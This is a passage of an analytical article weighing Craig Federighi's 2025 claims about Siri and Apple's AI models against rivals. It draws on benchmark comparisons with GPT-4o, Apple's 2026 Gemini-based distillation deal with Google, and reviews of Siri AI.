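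Apple kept integration, though. Siri AI still works from anywhere in the system and acts inside other apps, so "180°" is too strong. Apple added a chatbot to the plan Federighi had described after finding that people wanted one. One of the top-rated comments under MacRumors' report said he should have admitted that "we changed our mind based on consumer expectations". That is probably closer to what happened than his own explanation.

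## Whether Apple had fallen behind OpenAI and Google

Pointing people to ChatGPT did not explain why Apple's own assistant was so much weaker. Stern told Federighi that Apple had more engineers and cash than most companies, perhaps any, and asked, "Why couldn't you make it work?"

The gap was easy to see in June 2025. ChatGPT could hold a long spoken conversation, describe what a phone's camera was pointing at, and draw on earlier chats. Google's Gemini could look things up in a user's Gmail and calendar. On Samsung's Galaxy S25, which went on sale that February, it could also handle a request involving several apps, such as finding a team's fixtures and adding them to the calendar. Amazon was gradually giving US customers access to an early version of Alexa+, a rebuilt Alexa that could book a taxi or a restaurant table. Siri could handle simple requests, such as setting a timer, and passed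 harder questions to ChatGPT.

Analysts were mostly unimpressed by that week's keynote. Angelo Zino of the research firm CFRA called it a "dud", according to Liedtke, and Forrester's Dipanjan Chatterjee warned that "the end of the Siri runway is coming up fast". Francisco Jeronimo of IDC was kinder and saw "careful calibration". Apple's shares fell by more than 1% that day and were down 20% for the year. But investors were also worried about tariffs and a court case that threatened the $20 billion Google paid Apple each year, so the share price is weak evidence about Apple's AI.

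Federighi told Stern that nobody else was automating devices well, and that AI would play out over decades. Later in the interview, he said that Apple's server model was in the same class as GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT.

### "No one's doing it really well right now"

Federighi was talking about "automating capabilities on devices in a reliable way", meaning software that carries out actions for the user. Evidence from the time mostly supports him. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser. OpenAI reported that the model behind it completed 38% of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, while people completed about 72%.

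Many of those tasks are harder than playing a podcast, so the 38% can't be compared with the two-thirds to 80% that Robby Walker gave for Apple's V1. Still, one of the leading AI companies was failing at most of these computer tasks. Amazon had also struggled. It first showed a generative version of Alexa in September 2023 but didn't start giving customers access until spring 2025.

But Federighi's reply addressed only part of what Siri was missing. Siri also couldn't find Mom's flight in an email, which is a search problem, and Gemini could already search Gmail.

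In his reply, Federighi also made doing it "really well" the standard, when rivals had at least released something. Galaxy owners could try requests that crossed several apps and judge the results. A reader commenting on AppleInsider's defense of Apple thought most customers "would take a half baked AI Siri over the current Siri". That view is reasonable for search, where a wrong answer usually wastes a few seconds, but much less persuasive for an assistant that might send a message to the wrong person.

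Apple's rivals continued developing their assistants while it worked on V2. OpenAI built an agent into ChatGPT in July 2025. In February 2026, Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US, and Google announced a test version of Gemini that could operate some taxi and food-delivery apps on new phones. Federighi had told Stern that Apple "wanted to be the first", but Siri AI came later, in September.

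By the time Apple announced Siri AI, rivals had "already moved on to agents" that could write code, search through files and use apps, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late*. Federighi told reporters that it was "very early days" for helpful agents that work through long tasks. He had given much the same reply a year earlier, but it was now harder to defend. In the same session, he said Apple's own developers were using agents to write code.

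### A change lasting decades

Federighi also argued that AI would affect Apple's industry and society "for decades to come", so Apple did not need to release the wrong product just to be first. He said this moments after telling Stern that Apple had wanted to be first. Apple had also advertised the new Siri before it was ready, so patience was not the original plan, though it may have been the right policy once V1 had failed.

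Two weeks after the conference, Lyons (2025), in *WWDC25*, questioned the press's talk of Apple "catching up", which assumed that Apple was in the same race as OpenAI and Google. AppleInsider was more certain and wrote that Apple was "running a totally different race", though one reader replied, "There is no other race." Ben Thompson's argument for relying on partners also makes lateness less alarming, since a company that doesn't plan to build the best model can wait and use someone else's.

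Some analysts still held this view a year later. IDC's *WWDC 2026* (2026) noted that Apple has rarely been first to a trend. Ray Wang of Constellation Research told Axios that Apple had probably served consumers well by putting their privacy and security first, and that it "doesn't matter" if this made Apple slower.

The best reason to believe them is Apple's control of the iPhone. A phone has too little memory for every app to include its own large language model, so developers have good reason to use the one the system provides. That week Apple let them use its small on-device model for free. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, conceded that Apple might be behind but called this control "a huge advantage". Unlike any start-up, Apple can also put a new assistant on a great many phones with one software update.

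The argument works less well for people who build software. Wang made an exception for developers, who see everything else happening "at AI speed" and want Apple to move faster. Waiting also gives customers time to get used to competitors' products. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years has two years of conversations there that Siri doesn't have.

A long period of change does not mean that a company can join at any point. Federighi compared AI to the internet, a change that has also lasted for decades. Google was not the first search engine, which supports his case. But Microsoft, which like Apple had plenty of cash and engineers, launched Bing in 2009 and never came close to catching Google.

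Being late probably didn't hurt Apple much with iPhone owners who were content to wait for Siri, but it hurt Apple more in AI models, although Federighi had told Stern that Apple's were already competitive.

### "GPT-4o class in many regards"

Stern asked whether Apple wanted its own models to have some of the capabilities of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. "We already are," Federighi replied. He said the newest model on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for the phone, was "GPT-4o class in many regards".

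Apple published its own evidence that week. Apple (2025) had people grade its model's answers against those of other models. In a test like this, graders compare two answers to the same prompt and either prefer one or call it a tie. Apple reported the share of prompts on which its model won, tied and lost. The prompts covered 13 kinds of work, including summarizing, coding and mathematics.

The server model did well against Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model of similar size. But Apple described it as "behind larger models such as Qwen-3-235B and the proprietary GPT-4o". It was also behind GPT-4o on questions about images.

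A model can lose a head-to-head comparison overall and still give many answers that are just as good as the other model's. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports that Apple's server model beat a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 25.8% of prompts and lost on 23.7%, so the graders must have called about half of them ties. Apple's model did worse than GPT-4o in every test the article reports.

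Apple revised its charts on 17 July 2025 to match the model versions in a fuller paper, but its verdict on GPT-4o did not change. The paper, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025), also gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests:

| Test | Apple's server model | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 80.2 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
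| MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU) | 74.6 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 87.1 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

Apple's model trailed GPT-4o by three to nine points, giving about a third more wrong answers in mathematics and nearly 60% more on the multilingual questions. Llama 4 Scout also beat Apple's model on all three tests, even though the graders had favored Apple's model over Scout. The ranking therefore depends partly on what is measured, which makes Federighi's "in many regards" easier to defend.

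"GPT-4o class" could refer to the jobs Apple was using its model for, such as summarizing an email or turning notes into a table. The model may well have matched GPT-4o on these. Apple's results don't rule it out, because they were broken down by language and not by kind of work. But the phrase was generous as a description of the model's general ability, since Apple's own graders had preferred GPT-4o.

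GPT-4o was also an easy standard, since OpenAI had released it in May 2024 and both OpenAI and Google had stronger models by June 2025. Neowin's *Apple's AI models still trail behind OpenAI's GPT-4o despite latest update* suggested that Apple had picked GPT-4o to make its own results look "relatively decent", and predicted a much wider gap against OpenAI's o-series or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Apple's defense, most people who opened ChatGPT got GPT-4o. 9to5Mac's *Apple just gave developers access to its new local AI models* argued that Apple's models didn't need to be the world's most powerful to be useful.

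Outsiders could not easily check any of this because Apple offered no public way to query the server model directly. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) created one by working out how Apple's devices communicate with its servers, and tested the model between December 2025 and early March 2026.

Apple's model scored noticeably below the company's published figures when tested with five worked examples before each MMLU question, a method Apple had used in 2024. When the model could reason step by step, its score was between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. These results make Apple's figures broadly believable, though the scores depend on how the questions are asked.

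Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the model was less accurate than most competitors but "in a comparable region". The leaders had moved further ahead, however. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro beat it by 16.7% to 22.8% on MMLU, depending on the method, and the gap to the top models was wider still on a harder version of the test. (They took the rivals' scores from a public leaderboard that didn't state how the models had been prompted, so the exact margins are uncertain.)

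### The agreement with Google

While those tests were under way, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement on 12 January 2026, published by Google (2026), that the next Apple Foundation Models, the family behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". These models would help power the new Siri. The companies said that Apple had evaluated the options and decided that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for its own models.

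At a press session in June 2026, covered in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, Federighi said Apple did not use the Gemini app's code, the models Google offers its own customers, or Google Search as the basis for answers. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," he said. He said Apple's own software decides where to send a request, searches personal data and acts inside apps.

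His colleague Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple had refined four of its new models using the output of Google's best Gemini models. This is a form of distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Two of the four run on the device. Apple says the larger of these has 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only one to four billion at a time, depending on the request.

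A fifth model, AFM Cloud Pro, handles the hardest requests. Subramanya said it was similar in quality to Google's best models. It runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and Apple says the same privacy guarantees apply there as on its own servers. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) quotes Subramanya as calling the new models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini".

Both men were right, but Federighi's list of exclusions could leave the wrong impression. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quoted his line that Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its customers, and someone who heard only that might think Google's part was small. Federighi was answering a worry about privacy, where it matters a great deal whose servers see a request and what they keep. But Apple's models learned from Google's, and that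 matters more to the question of who was ahead in AI.

Apple's agreement with Google fits the spirit of what Federighi said in 2025, but using Gemini to build Apple's own models goes well beyond what he was describing. He told Stern that Apple would keep improving its own models but wanted customers to have "the best of everything". He was explaining why Apple let people use ChatGPT and, for programming, Anthropic's models alongside its own.

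The agreement weakens Federighi's reply about GPT-4o more than his other replies. Stern had asked whether Apple wanted to make models with such capabilities itself, and Federighi said it was already doing so. Seven months later, Apple judged that another company's technology was the best starting point. This shows that a "GPT-4o class" model was not enough for the Siri that Apple wanted by 2026. It doesn't prove that Federighi was wrong about the 2025 model, which could have matched GPT-4o at many things and still been too weak for that Siri.

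The agreement both supports and weakens the argument about decades. Apple found a way to recover from a late start, as patient companies are supposed to, but it did so with help from Google, whose Android is the iPhone's main competitor.

### Siri AI against its rivals

Federico Viticci, who runs the Apple site MacStories, spent a month with the test version of Siri AI and compared it with the tools he used for work. Viticci (2026) wrote in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* that its models are "a far cry" from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and feel like models from two years earlier. He had tried to replace OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with Siri AI and decided that this was the wrong approach. Siri AI was not an agent, and it did not yet support third-party apps.

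That is hard to reconcile with Subramanya's claim of quality similar to the best Gemini models. But the claim covered only AFM Cloud Pro, and Siri sends easier requests to smaller models, so a month of ordinary use may have involved that model only some of the time. Apple published no benchmark results when it introduced the new models, so outsiders could not use its figures to check the claim.

Viticci still expected Siri AI to be a great success with most people and a serious threat to ChatGPT's free version. Claude and ChatGPT were more intelligent inside their own apps, but only Siri could work across the whole iPhone, where it was intelligent "enough" for routine tasks. On this view, Apple starts with ordinary users and adds what experts need later.

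Joswiak defended Siri AI in a similar way in October 2026. He told TIME that Apple Intelligence was for "everyday people" and not the "lunatic fringe", according to MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak Says Apple Isn't Focused on Making AI for 'Lunatic Fringe'* (2026). AppleInsider's *Joswiak* (2026) interpreted the "fringe" as people in Silicon Valley who praise tools like Claude and Grok.

This fairly describes someone who tries to run a software project from Siri, but it doesn't answer the original complaint well. That complaint came largely from everyday people, who had wanted Siri to find a flight in their email. Hundreds of millions of them were already using ChatGPT.
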